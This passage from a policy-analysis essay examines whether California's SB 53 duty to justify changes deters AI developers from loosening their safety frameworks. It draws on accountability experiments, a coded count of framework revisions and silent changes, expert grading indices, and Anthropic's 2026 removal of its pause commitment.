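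Coders then rated the complexity of each person's thoughts from 1 to 7. A flat statement that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1, and an answer that weighed the horror of some crimes against the danger of executing an innocent person scored 3. Expecting to have to explain their views made people more self-critical if they wrote before taking a position, and less so if they had already taken one. Among those who wrote before taking a position, the average was 1.56 for people who answered anonymously and 2.05 for people who expected to face a stranger of unknown views. Among those who had already taken a position, the averages were 1.64 and 1.39 respectively. The differences were statistically clear but small, and even the most thoughtful group averaged near the simple end of the scale.

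The experiment also tested whether people change their position because of who will hear about it, which is closer to deterrence. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, participants who wrote before taking a position averaged 4.8 if they were anonymous, about 5.5 if they expected a liberal listener, and about 4.4 if they expected a conservative one. Participants who took a position before writing did not shift significantly towards either listener.

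Every participant knew about the coming conversation before taking a position, but they thought harder or adapted to their audience only if they also worked through their thoughts before committing themselves. This matters under SB 53 because the law gives developers 30 days to publish their reasons.

Larkfield's management adopted its amendment on 25 May and published a justification on 24 June. If nobody tried to write the justification until June, the managers were like the participants who had marked the scale first, and they probably put their effort into defending the amendment. If the board had a draft justification on 25 May, someone had at least tried to write out the case while the board could still drop the amendment. SB 53 permits both sequences. Requiring the justification before a change takes effect would make late drafting harder, although managers could still decide informally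 and then ask for a draft.

A developer also knows more about its audience than people who expect to meet a stranger. It can guess that safety researchers will dislike a loosening and that some investors will welcome it. The 1989 experiment suggests that such a developer is more likely to shift towards its expected audience's views than to examine its own reasoning. Whether the duty deters a loosening would then depend on whose reaction worries management most.

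The tendency to defend earlier decisions could also protect a safety framework. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers put the most additional money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Managers who have publicly championed a safety framework may be just as reluctant to admit that part of it was a mistake. The duty to give reasons would then discourage them from loosening useless commitments as well as valuable ones.

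Managers who do change course will probably look for an excuse that the public accepts. In an experiment by Tetlock and a co-author, participants had to account for a stock investment that had failed for reasons nobody could have foreseen. They were particularly likely to say that they could not have known, and to deny responsibility. Their excuse closely resembles the one that rescued the president's approval rating, since a leader who cites new information is also saying that the promise was reasonable when it was made. A developer could give the same excuse even if it had foreseen the problem.

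### Whether disclosure frees people to behave worse

Publishing an explanation might even make a developer bolder about loosening its commitments. The main evidence comes from research on conflicts of interest, in which an adviser gains by giving bad advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high, and the researchers varied whether the estimators knew this.

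Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues give two reasons. The advisers felt that giving fair warning had freed them from some of their duty to be honest, which psychologists call moral licensing. They also expected listeners to discount the advice, so they inflated it to compensate. Listeners did not discount it enough, so disclosure could leave them worse off than no disclosure.

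The advisers disclosed a motive, but listeners still had to guess how far it had distorted the advice. A justification duty requires a developer to publish the changed text, so the developer cannot make the new commitment look stronger than it is to anyone who reads both versions. Moral licensing could still occur if managers came to feel that they could remove any safeguard as long as they explained the removal openly, but Cain and colleagues did not study that situation.

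The listeners' behaviour carries over more directly to Larkfield's case. Anyone reading Larkfield's justification knows that the company benefits from being believed, and should discount its claims for that reason. The coin-jar results suggest that readers will discount them too little. If so, the value of m for self-serving reasons will be too high even when the company's interest is obvious.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, followed up both parts of the result. Two of their studies examined moral licensing and strategic exaggeration among advisers, and another showed that disclosure backfires when listeners don't discount the advice enough. Showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side partly remedied the problem. The equivalent for a safety framework would be an independent assessment published next to the developer's own account, but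 none of the American laws requires one when a developer changes its framework.

Real advisers, unlike those in the original experiment, often have a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to another experiment with coin jars. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. Competition could discipline AI developers in the same way, but only if customers penalise bad safety reasoning as readily as the clients in the experiment could penalise bad estimates. Those clients eventually find out what is in the jar, whereas a customer may never learn whether a safeguard that Larkfield dropped would have prevented anything.

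Laboratory results on disclosure still conflict. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that some experiments find benefits and that feedback, sanctions and social norms may prevent the perverse effects. They object that the favourable experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped create the disputed theory, so he is partly defending his own work, but the objection is relevant to AI developers because a manager who sincerely overrates the company's internal tests will write a more convincing justification than a liar. SB 53 also exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

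The coin-jar experiment is also limited as a test of deterrence because the researchers assigned conflicts of interest that the advisers could not get rid of. It shows how people behave once they have a conflict to disclose, but not whether the prospect of disclosure would have led them to avoid the conflict. A justification duty is meant to influence whether a developer changes its framework in the first place, and the developer can avoid the duty by leaving the framework alone.

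### Professionals, companies and AI developers

Company boards decide differently from survey respondents and laboratory participants. A company's decision may involve executives, engineers and lawyers over several weeks, and a release may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Lawyers might catch a weak argument that one person would have missed, or they might help everyone settle on the same excuse.

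The few experiments with professionals had mixed results. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Even when they were accountable, they sometimes favoured information that was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to over the most accurate information. Professional regulators did better in a study by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University. Given conflicting and incomplete information, the regulators who felt accountable recalled it more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. An AI developer's managers resemble the advertising staff more closely, since both have commercial clients to please.

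*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers' chapter about intelligence agencies, warns that judging people by whether they followed a proper process can turn the process into a ritual for deflecting awkward questions. People then spend their effort on looking rigorous. A duty to publish a justification could be abused in the same way if there is no standard for what the justification must contain. Tetlock and Mellers suggest adding some accountability for results. This would be difficult for catastrophic risks, because a developer could remove a valuable safeguard and see no bad outcome for years.

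Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how audiences react when an AI developer drops a safety pledge, or on how having to explain that decision affects the managers who make it. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments, but the latest dates from 2016, seven years before Anthropic published its first safety framework.

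The missing experiments would not be hard to design. Researchers could show corporate buyers of AI systems an account of Larkfield's amendment that came with no reason, a test result, a complaint about competitors or a vague sentence about evolving risks. Some buyers would also read a critic's reply. The buyers would then choose between Larkfield and a stricter rival at a realistic difference in price. To study the decision to loosen a commitment, researchers could ask experienced managers whether to drop a safeguard. Half would draft the public justification before choosing and half afterwards. If the managers who drafted first kept the safeguard more often, legislators would have a reason to move the deadline for publishing a justification to before the change takes effect.

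## What a count of framework revisions shows

Nobody has run those experiments, but developers have been revising their frameworks since 2024, and most of the old versions survive. In September 2026 Zhu compared the versions commitment by commitment. The comparison mainly shows whether outsiders can tell when a commitment has been loosened, but it also gives a first, rough indication of whether loosening became rarer after SB 53 took effect.

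### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu's collection covers 12 developers and 19 labelled revisions, and includes any account the developer gave of each revision. Zhu traced 12 of the revisions in full. Anthropic published redlines for five of the other seven.

To trace commitments, the coder first lists every commitment in the older version, then looks for the passage in the newer version that governs the same thing, even if it has moved or been reworded. The coder then records whether the developer kept the commitment, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. The last three outcomes count as loosenings. Commitments that appear only in the newer version count as additions. The twelve comparisons produced 710 rows.

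SB 53 does not define "material," so Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer will disclose, or what must happen after a given test result. This definition covers replacing "will" with "may" but not renumbering a section. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

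In the last step, which measures visibility, the coder asks whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. Suppose Larkfield publishes a changelog with the amendment that makes outside testing optional. If Larkfield writes there that outside testing is now at the company's discretion, the change is announced. If it writes only that it has "updated its approach to external assurance", the change is partly announced, because readers know which area changed but not how. If it doesn't mention outside testing, the change is silent. Microsoft made a partial announcement when it reported "adjusting the update cadence" after moving its framework reviews from every six months to every twelve.

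Zhu calculates two rates because people can reasonably disagree about partial announcements:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The largest revision in the collection is Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its RSP, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 56 were loosenings, 4 were strengthenings and 26 were additions. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 67 percent (58/86), and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 31 percent (27/86).

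### How much a reader would learn

Developers published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which the accounts failed to cover 64 percent by the strict standard and 30 percent by the lenient one. About a third of the changes counted as covered only by the lenient standard, because the account mentioned the right area without saying what had changed or in which direction.

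| New version | Published | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Loosenings among changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic RSP 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| xAI, second draft | February 2025 | 1 | No account | No account | 100% |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| xAI | August 2025 | 34 | No account | No account | 63% |
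| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| xAI | December 2025 | 9 | No account | No account | 25% |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic RSP 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta, version 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| xAI | June 2026 | 44 | No account | No account | 71% |
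| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The rates exclude xAI because it published no account of any revision. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate from 64 to about 71 percent. Grouping changes by section lowers the rate. When Zhu counted a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, 49 percent of sections were silent on the strict standard and 20 percent on the lenient one.

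Anyone who compares the two versions can still find a silent change, so the rate measures only what a journalist or customer would miss by relying on the developer's summary. It is not an estimate of q or r, the chances that outsiders notice a loosening without the duty and with it, but it suggests that publishing an explanation may raise that chance less than the earlier example assumed.

Long explanations did little to reduce the share of silent changes. On the strict standard, 67 percent of the changes were silent in Anthropic's account of RSP 3.0, which ran to more than 14,000 words, compared with 48 percent in Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1, which had 358 words in six bullet points. The strict rate was 61 percent for accounts that listed changes and 70 percent for those written as continuous prose, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance among eight accounts. Accounts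 with more separate items tended to have lower rates (a correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover.

Developers also changed frameworks without announcing any revision. Zhu found nine cases where a company replaced a file but kept the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's replacement file contained two material changes.

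### How many of the changes were loosenings

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent were loosenings. That figure excludes 173 additions of new commitments. If additions are included, loosenings make up 48 percent of all material changes. The rule for mixed changes also raises the 75 percent figure, which falls to 70 percent if mixed changes are excluded.

The count shows that developers cut back existing promises far more often than they strengthened them, which makes it hard to argue that loosening is too rare to need a deterrent. It doesn't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because it gives every change the same weight, and ten new promises to publish reports might not make up for one lost promise to withhold a dangerous model.

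Developers were also less open about loosenings than about strengthenings. On the strict standard, 70 percent of loosenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the gap narrows to 33 percent against 30 percent. The full breakdown, calculated from Zhu's counts, shows why the gap narrows.

| How the developer's account treated the change | Loosenings (187) | Strengthenings (54) |
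|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30% | 48% |
| Partly announced | 37% | 22% |
| Silent | 33% | 30% |

Developers left loosenings and strengthenings out of their accounts of revisions about equally often. When they did mention a change, they were more likely to be vague about a loosening. A company might typically say that it had "refined" its thresholds, and readers would have to compare the two versions of the framework to learn that the thresholds had become less precise.

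A difference of about 18 points would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time if every change were independent, but changes in the same revision are not independent because they have the same authors and the same account. A cruder check treats each revision as one observation. Loosenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, and a fair coin would come up heads at least seven times out of eight about 3.5 percent of the time. Some of the revisions had only two or four strengthenings to compare, so the pattern is only suggestive.

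Zhu considers two explanations. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, which described how specialisation stops any part of an organisation from seeing the whole. People who write a changelog would then record the changes they had in mind and miss others. But they would miss strengthenings as often as loosenings, so Zhu thinks the second explanation, decoupling, fits better. Decoupling is the gap between what an organisation formally displays and what it does. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide changes, since the writers may be keener to describe new measures.

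A company that expected nobody to mind a loosening would have no reason to describe it less plainly than a strengthening. If this difference is deliberate, developers do expect a loosening to hurt them, and they respond by describing it vaguely instead of keeping the commitment.

### Before and after SB 53 took effect

Zhu compared framework revisions made before and after 1 January 2026. If the justification duty deterred loosening, loosenings should have become less common after that date, and the rate of silence should have fallen if the duty made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate of silence rose from 60 percent across the three earlier revisions to 67 percent across the five later ones. Loosenings fell from 78 to 72 percent of changes to existing commitments, in a comparison that includes xAI and so has six revisions on each side.

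Neither figure is a good test of the law. SB 53 doesn't require developers to list their changes, so a developer could comply fully without reducing the rate of silence. The loosening share can fall because developers strengthened more commitments, even if they loosened just as many. As a share of all commitments in the older versions, including unchanged ones, loosened commitments rose from 41 to 45 percent.

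The later group also includes revisions that the duty may not have covered. Brookings estimates that SB 53 applies to about five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That list, which Brookings does not present as complete, omits xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

Anthropic's inclusion in Zhu's later group is a clearer problem. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and presented it as the document that SB 53 requires. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on The Midas Project's monitoring, describes this document as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The RSP remained a voluntary policy, but its 2026 revision accounts for more than a third of the material changes in the later group.

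Leaving out Naver, and leaving out Anthropic both before and after the date, changes the results considerably. The right-hand columns and bottom row of this table are calculated from Zhu's counts.

| Measure | All, before | All, after | Without Anthropic, before | Without Anthropic and Naver, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material changes that were silent (strict) | 60% | 67% | 65% | 66% |
| Loosenings as a share of changes to existing commitments | 78% | 72% | 76% | 57% |
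| Loosenings as a share of all existing commitments | 41% | 45% | 33% | 28% |

The rise in silence disappears, and loosening now looks less common after the law on both measures. These results should not be credited to SB 53, because the comparison is partly between different companies. Meta and Microsoft each revised their frameworks only once in this period, both times after the law took effect. Only two of the remaining developers revised their frameworks both before and after that date, and their loosening shares moved in opposite directions. Google DeepMind's fell from 74 to 38 percent, while xAI's rose from 59 percent across three revisions to 71 percent in the fourth.

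The choice of revisions also affects the silence rate. Anthropic has published five redlines, four of them since January 2026. A redline marks every change, so Zhu assigns the redlined revisions a silence rate of zero and leaves them out of the pooled figures. Including them would lower the rate for the period after the law took effect, but probably only slightly, since the one redlined revision Zhu traced contained five material changes.

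There is no control group either, because too few developers outside SB 53's reach revised their frameworks. Even a large shift in January 2026 would have had several possible causes. The EU Code of Practice, which has its own changelog rules, had applied since August 2025, and every company was releasing more capable models to compete with the others.

The data show no sign that developers rushed to loosen their frameworks just before the duty began. The only traced revision from the last three months of 2025 is xAI's, dated 30 December, and it loosened one commitment out of 43. A single revision can't rule out a rush elsewhere.

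The most relevant revisions are missing from the count. Anthropic changed its compliance framework in March, June and July 2026, when the justification duty was in force and applied to that document. Zhu could not trace those changes because Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from the website that hosted them.

### How reliable the coding is

Language models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 rows, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu then decided 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. No other person coded the data independently.

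Zhu tested the results by having the same model repeat the coding three times without seeing the earlier codes. The repeat runs agreed well with one another but less well with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change, because they applied the "partly announced" label much more often. Zhu re-examined the 249 disputed rows, had new copies of the model code them without seeing Zhu's decisions, and reviewed the remaining disagreements.

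This process moved many changes from silent to partly announced, which reduced the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent because it counts partly announced changes as silent too. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how generously the coder reads a vague sentence, and the strict rate is safer to quote.

In a final check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Agreement is often measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.667 as too low even for tentative conclusions. The two models scored above 0.9 on whether a change was material and on its direction, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it. Their results were still broadly similar to Zhu's. Their coding gave a strict rate of 52 and 55 percent in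 the sample, compared with Zhu's 58, and a loosening share of 78 and 77 percent, compared with Zhu's 85.

Agreement between similar models could reflect shared mistakes. All of them applied rules that Zhu wrote, and Zhu, who had a hypothesis to test, settled the disputed cases. Zhu's corrections mostly weakened the findings, which is a reason to trust them. Every model also came from Anthropic and may have been biased in coding the company's revisions, which supply 165 of the 392 changes with an account. The loosening share is 67 percent without Anthropic, so that finding does not depend on how the models coded Anthropic's changes. Zhu has released the texts, the codes and the instructions, so a few human coders could check a sample within days.

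### What expert scoring adds

A count like this needs to be read alongside judgments of how much the changes matter. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of the same twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a framework less credit for saying that a company "may" do something than that it "will". Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, deliberately set an ambitious standard. But a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so developers could do much better by adopting practices that others already use.

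A developer whose framework scores low because it promises little has little to loosen, so a count of loosenings can make it look steadier than a rival that promised more and later loosened its commitments.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and some of the companies' scores fell. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the companies had weakened some commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. They added that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company made such a change because it learned something or because it lowered its standards, and that a company might simplify its public text while improving what it does internally. Zhu's count supports their description of the two revisions, since xAI published no account of its changes and Google DeepMind's announcement did not fully identify any of the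 17 loosenings in version 3.0 of its framework.

Stelling and colleagues present Anthropic's RSP 3.0 as an example of a revision with extensive public reasoning, while Zhu found that two-thirds of its changes were silent under the strict standard. Both accounts are right, because Anthropic explained at length why it was abandoning its central commitment but did not list the dozens of other changes it made at the same time.

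Stelling and colleagues also found a kind of loosening that can't be detected by comparing texts. Several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have released, or allow a developer to relax its safeguards if competitors lack them. When one company lowers its standards, others can then lower theirs without changing the text of their frameworks. Under SB 53 that would not be a modification, so they would not have to justify it.

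The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies from A to F on a much wider range of practices. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, and each decided how to weight them. The summary reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* presented this as the panel's verdict, but the index's more detailed chapter attributes it to individual reviewers, one who criticised Anthropic's retreat and one who described similar retreats at the other three companies. The finding is better understood as the opinion of one or two experts, which the institute chose to highlight, than as the shared view of all seven.

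Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The index is not fully independent of the study by Stelling and colleagues, because SaferAI supplied the indicators and some of the evidence for the chapter on safety frameworks, although the reviewers decided the grades.

The two methods can treat the same document very differently, as they did with Meta's 2026 revision. Zhu's count is fairly favourable, with 57 additions, 13 strengthenings and 11 loosenings, while the reviewer for the index picked out the retreat on pausing. Unlike a count, a review can take into account that one of those loosenings matters more than most of the additions. But another researcher can repeat Zhu's count row by row, whereas the institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so nobody can work out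 how much the pause commitments affected them.

Grades could deter loosening in a way that a list of 86 changes can't, because customers can understand a letter grade as easily as a restaurant's hygiene grade. So far the index has not penalised loosening much. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in the winter 2025 edition and C+ again after RSP 3.0, and its safety framework still had the best grade of the nine companies. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the loosening. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey it sends to companies was already influencing their internal discussions, and pointed to growing participation. That participation shows that companies are paying attention, but not that they have kept a commitment because of the survey.

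### A duty to list each change

Zhu concludes that SB 53 requires the wrong document, because a justification need not say what changed. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text.

In the March 2026 entry of its compliance framework's changelog, for example, Anthropic says it revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't tell from this reason whether the thresholds became stricter or looser, and they could have found out only from the withdrawn texts.

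The earlier example assumed that the justification duty raised the chance that someone would notice a poorly justified loosening by Larkfield to 0.9. If a vague justification raises it only to 0.4, Larkfield's expected loss from such a loosening is 0.4 × 100 × 0.8, or 32, barely more than the 30 it faced with no duty. A clear list could bring the chance back to 0.9 and the expected loss to 72.

The easiest way to comply would be to publish a redline, which Zhu would accept. But a redline marks every edit without showing which ones matter. The one that Zhu traced had 15 marked passages for five material changes, and for two of the five, Anthropic did not state in the redline or anywhere else it published whether the commitment had become stricter or looser. In a revision the size of RSP 3.0, the important changes could be very hard to pick out. Zhu recognises that developers could satisfy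 the duty in form alone, which is a good reason not to accept a redline in place of the statement of direction.

That statement would depend on the developer's own judgment. Zhu's coders often disagreed about how clearly a company had announced a change, but they largely agreed on which changes were material and whether those changes loosened or tightened commitments, so classifying changes seems feasible. But developers would have more reason than Zhu's coders to call a loosening a clarification. Illinois's annual auditors could check the list starting in 2028, and California's ban on materially false statements might discourage the most misleading descriptions.

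The evidence that lists make changes more visible is weaker than the case for the duty implies. It rests on a weak pattern among eight accounts and on redlines, which mark every change by definition. It also comes from lists that companies wrote voluntarily, and a company required to write one might do so less willingly.

Outsiders may not need the developer to write the list. Zhu produced one for twelve revisions with the help of a language model, and a watchdog could do the same whenever a framework changes, as long as both versions are available. Requiring developers to keep every version online would demand less of them than requiring a list, and would prevent them from withdrawing old versions as Anthropic did. The EU's AI Office already receives every update from the Code's signatories, so it could start measuring silent changes without new powers. Still, if developers had to write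 the list, they could be held to it, because omitting a change would breach that duty.

Listing changes would not improve the commitments themselves. Gallagher makes this point about independent audits, arguing that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its compliance framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. A complete, accurate list of changes to a document with little substance would contain little worth reading. Listing changes could even give developers another reason to promise little from the start.

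## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026

From the start, Anthropic's RSP committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained the revision in more than 14,000 words. Zhu found that this account left many smaller changes unidentified, but the removal of the pause commitment was obvious to anyone who followed the subject. Outsiders had the new text and the company's reasons on the same day, so the case shows what can happen when a loosening is fully visible.

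### The old and new texts on pausing

Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment was weaker than its reputation suggests. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that year that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily if its models outpaced its safety procedures.

The wording had become firmer by May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the company's pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. It tied each dangerous capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon needed ASL-3, which meant strong defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights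 by criminals and other non-state attackers.

If Anthropic could not implement ASL-3 immediately, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also "pause training" of any model of equal or greater capability until it had "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

That sentence covered only ASL-3, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month, so by February 2026 the pause commitment mattered mostly for more capable models. For example, version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from state-level attackers, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic had not worked out ASL-4 in detail, but it had promised to do so before training or deploying such a model. If it could not meet the standard, it would have had to stop.

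Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) splits safeguards into a list the company plans to follow whatever its competitors do and a list it thinks the whole industry should follow. Anthropic moved protection against state-level theft to the industry list, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its own plans for models that dramatically speed up research include ambitious security projects, logging and analysing all critical development work, and publishing its assessment of the risk.

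In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same.

Neither situation is likely to arise often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With rivals that close, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that it was safely ahead. The other condition fails if even one competitor is careless, or is careful but secretive.

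### Anthropic's argument for the change

Anthropic's first premise is that one company cannot control the overall risk. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company concedes in the same passage of version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it expected the dilemma and was preparing for it.

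The second premise is that nobody can reliably tell when a model has become dangerous. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the ambiguous evidence made its case weak.

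Anthropic had reported the same difficulty with AI research two weeks earlier. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that reaching that conclusion required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

Anthropic's third premise was that the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible without help from governments or other companies. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that describes SL5, the report's top level of security for model weights, as "currently not possible". Governments had been slow to act, so no one was about to make Anthropic's competitors take the same precautions.

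The RAND example is weaker than it looks because the impossibility of SL5 does not establish that SL4 is out of reach for one company, though SL4 may be too. Version 2.2 required protection against state-level thieves and treated stricter protection only as a possible future need. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can automate AI research.

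Anthropic concluded from these premises that it should rewrite the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. By its own account, the company chose to amend the policy openly when it could have kept one that sounded strict but required little.

The argument works best against an open-ended pause triggered by an ambiguous test, because Anthropic might give up its position without persuading anyone else to stop. It is weaker against a shorter pause to finish a specific safeguard, because a company could take one and still compete. Anthropic did not publicly explain why it could not keep a limited commitment of that kind.

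Most people probably encountered a much shorter version of Anthropic's argument. Firstpost reported that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Reduced to a sentence, Anthropic's reasoning sounds like the excuse that everyone else is carrying on. Levy and colleagues' experiments didn't test that excuse.

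### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, which safeguards it has, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic argues that competitors would create similar dangers anyway, it must describe what it knows about those competitors. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, must then approve the report. California's legislators had considered a duty to explain risky releases but left it out of SB 53, so in this respect Anthropic took on more than the law requires.

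Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to lower goals merely because it has missed them. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic, which both set this goal and judged the result, reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

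The third addition is external review, which is required only when a Risk Report covers a model above the AI research threshold and the report's redactions would stop an outside expert from judging its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can't easily decide who was right about the threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence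 METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions would keep useful information from other developers.

These additions give outsiders more to criticise, and METR's disagreement would probably not have appeared in a company's own report. But they don't replace the old requirement to stop training when safeguards were missing. Under the new text, Anthropic describes what is missing, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually decide whether to go ahead.

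### Objections to the decision

Even specialists who warmed to the revision, such as Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, worried that others would use it as an excuse. This worry is a problem for the argument that a pause is pointless if rivals won't pause. Any developer can make that argument, and it can be true for all of them as long as they all make it.

Anthropic responds in the appendix by promising to match careful competitors. It also reserves the strictest recommendations for a future in which outside bodies judge every developer's safety arguments. The promise to match gives rivals some reason to show they are careful, since doing so could oblige Anthropic to slow down. But one developer still has to go first, and Anthropic had been the company most closely associated with doing that.

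The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, raised the same concern about the example Anthropic had set. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought other companies would have little reason to make a commitment that even Anthropic could not keep. He thought newspaper accounts of Anthropic yielding to competitive pressure left a lot out but were not wrong.

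Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's underlying strategy. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" in which its safety practices push competitors to improve theirs. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best practices Anthropic has in mind are "woefully inadequate", so a race towards them is a poor reason to accelerate AI. No justification for a particular revision could answer this objection, because he doubts the strategy that the whole policy serves.

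### The charge of a broken promise

Other critics were more concerned with whether Anthropic had gone back on its word than with whether pausing was wise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post about the revision wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company. According to the commenter, the employees had contrasted the RSP with vaguer assurances and invited the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped giving any weight to such promises from AI companies.

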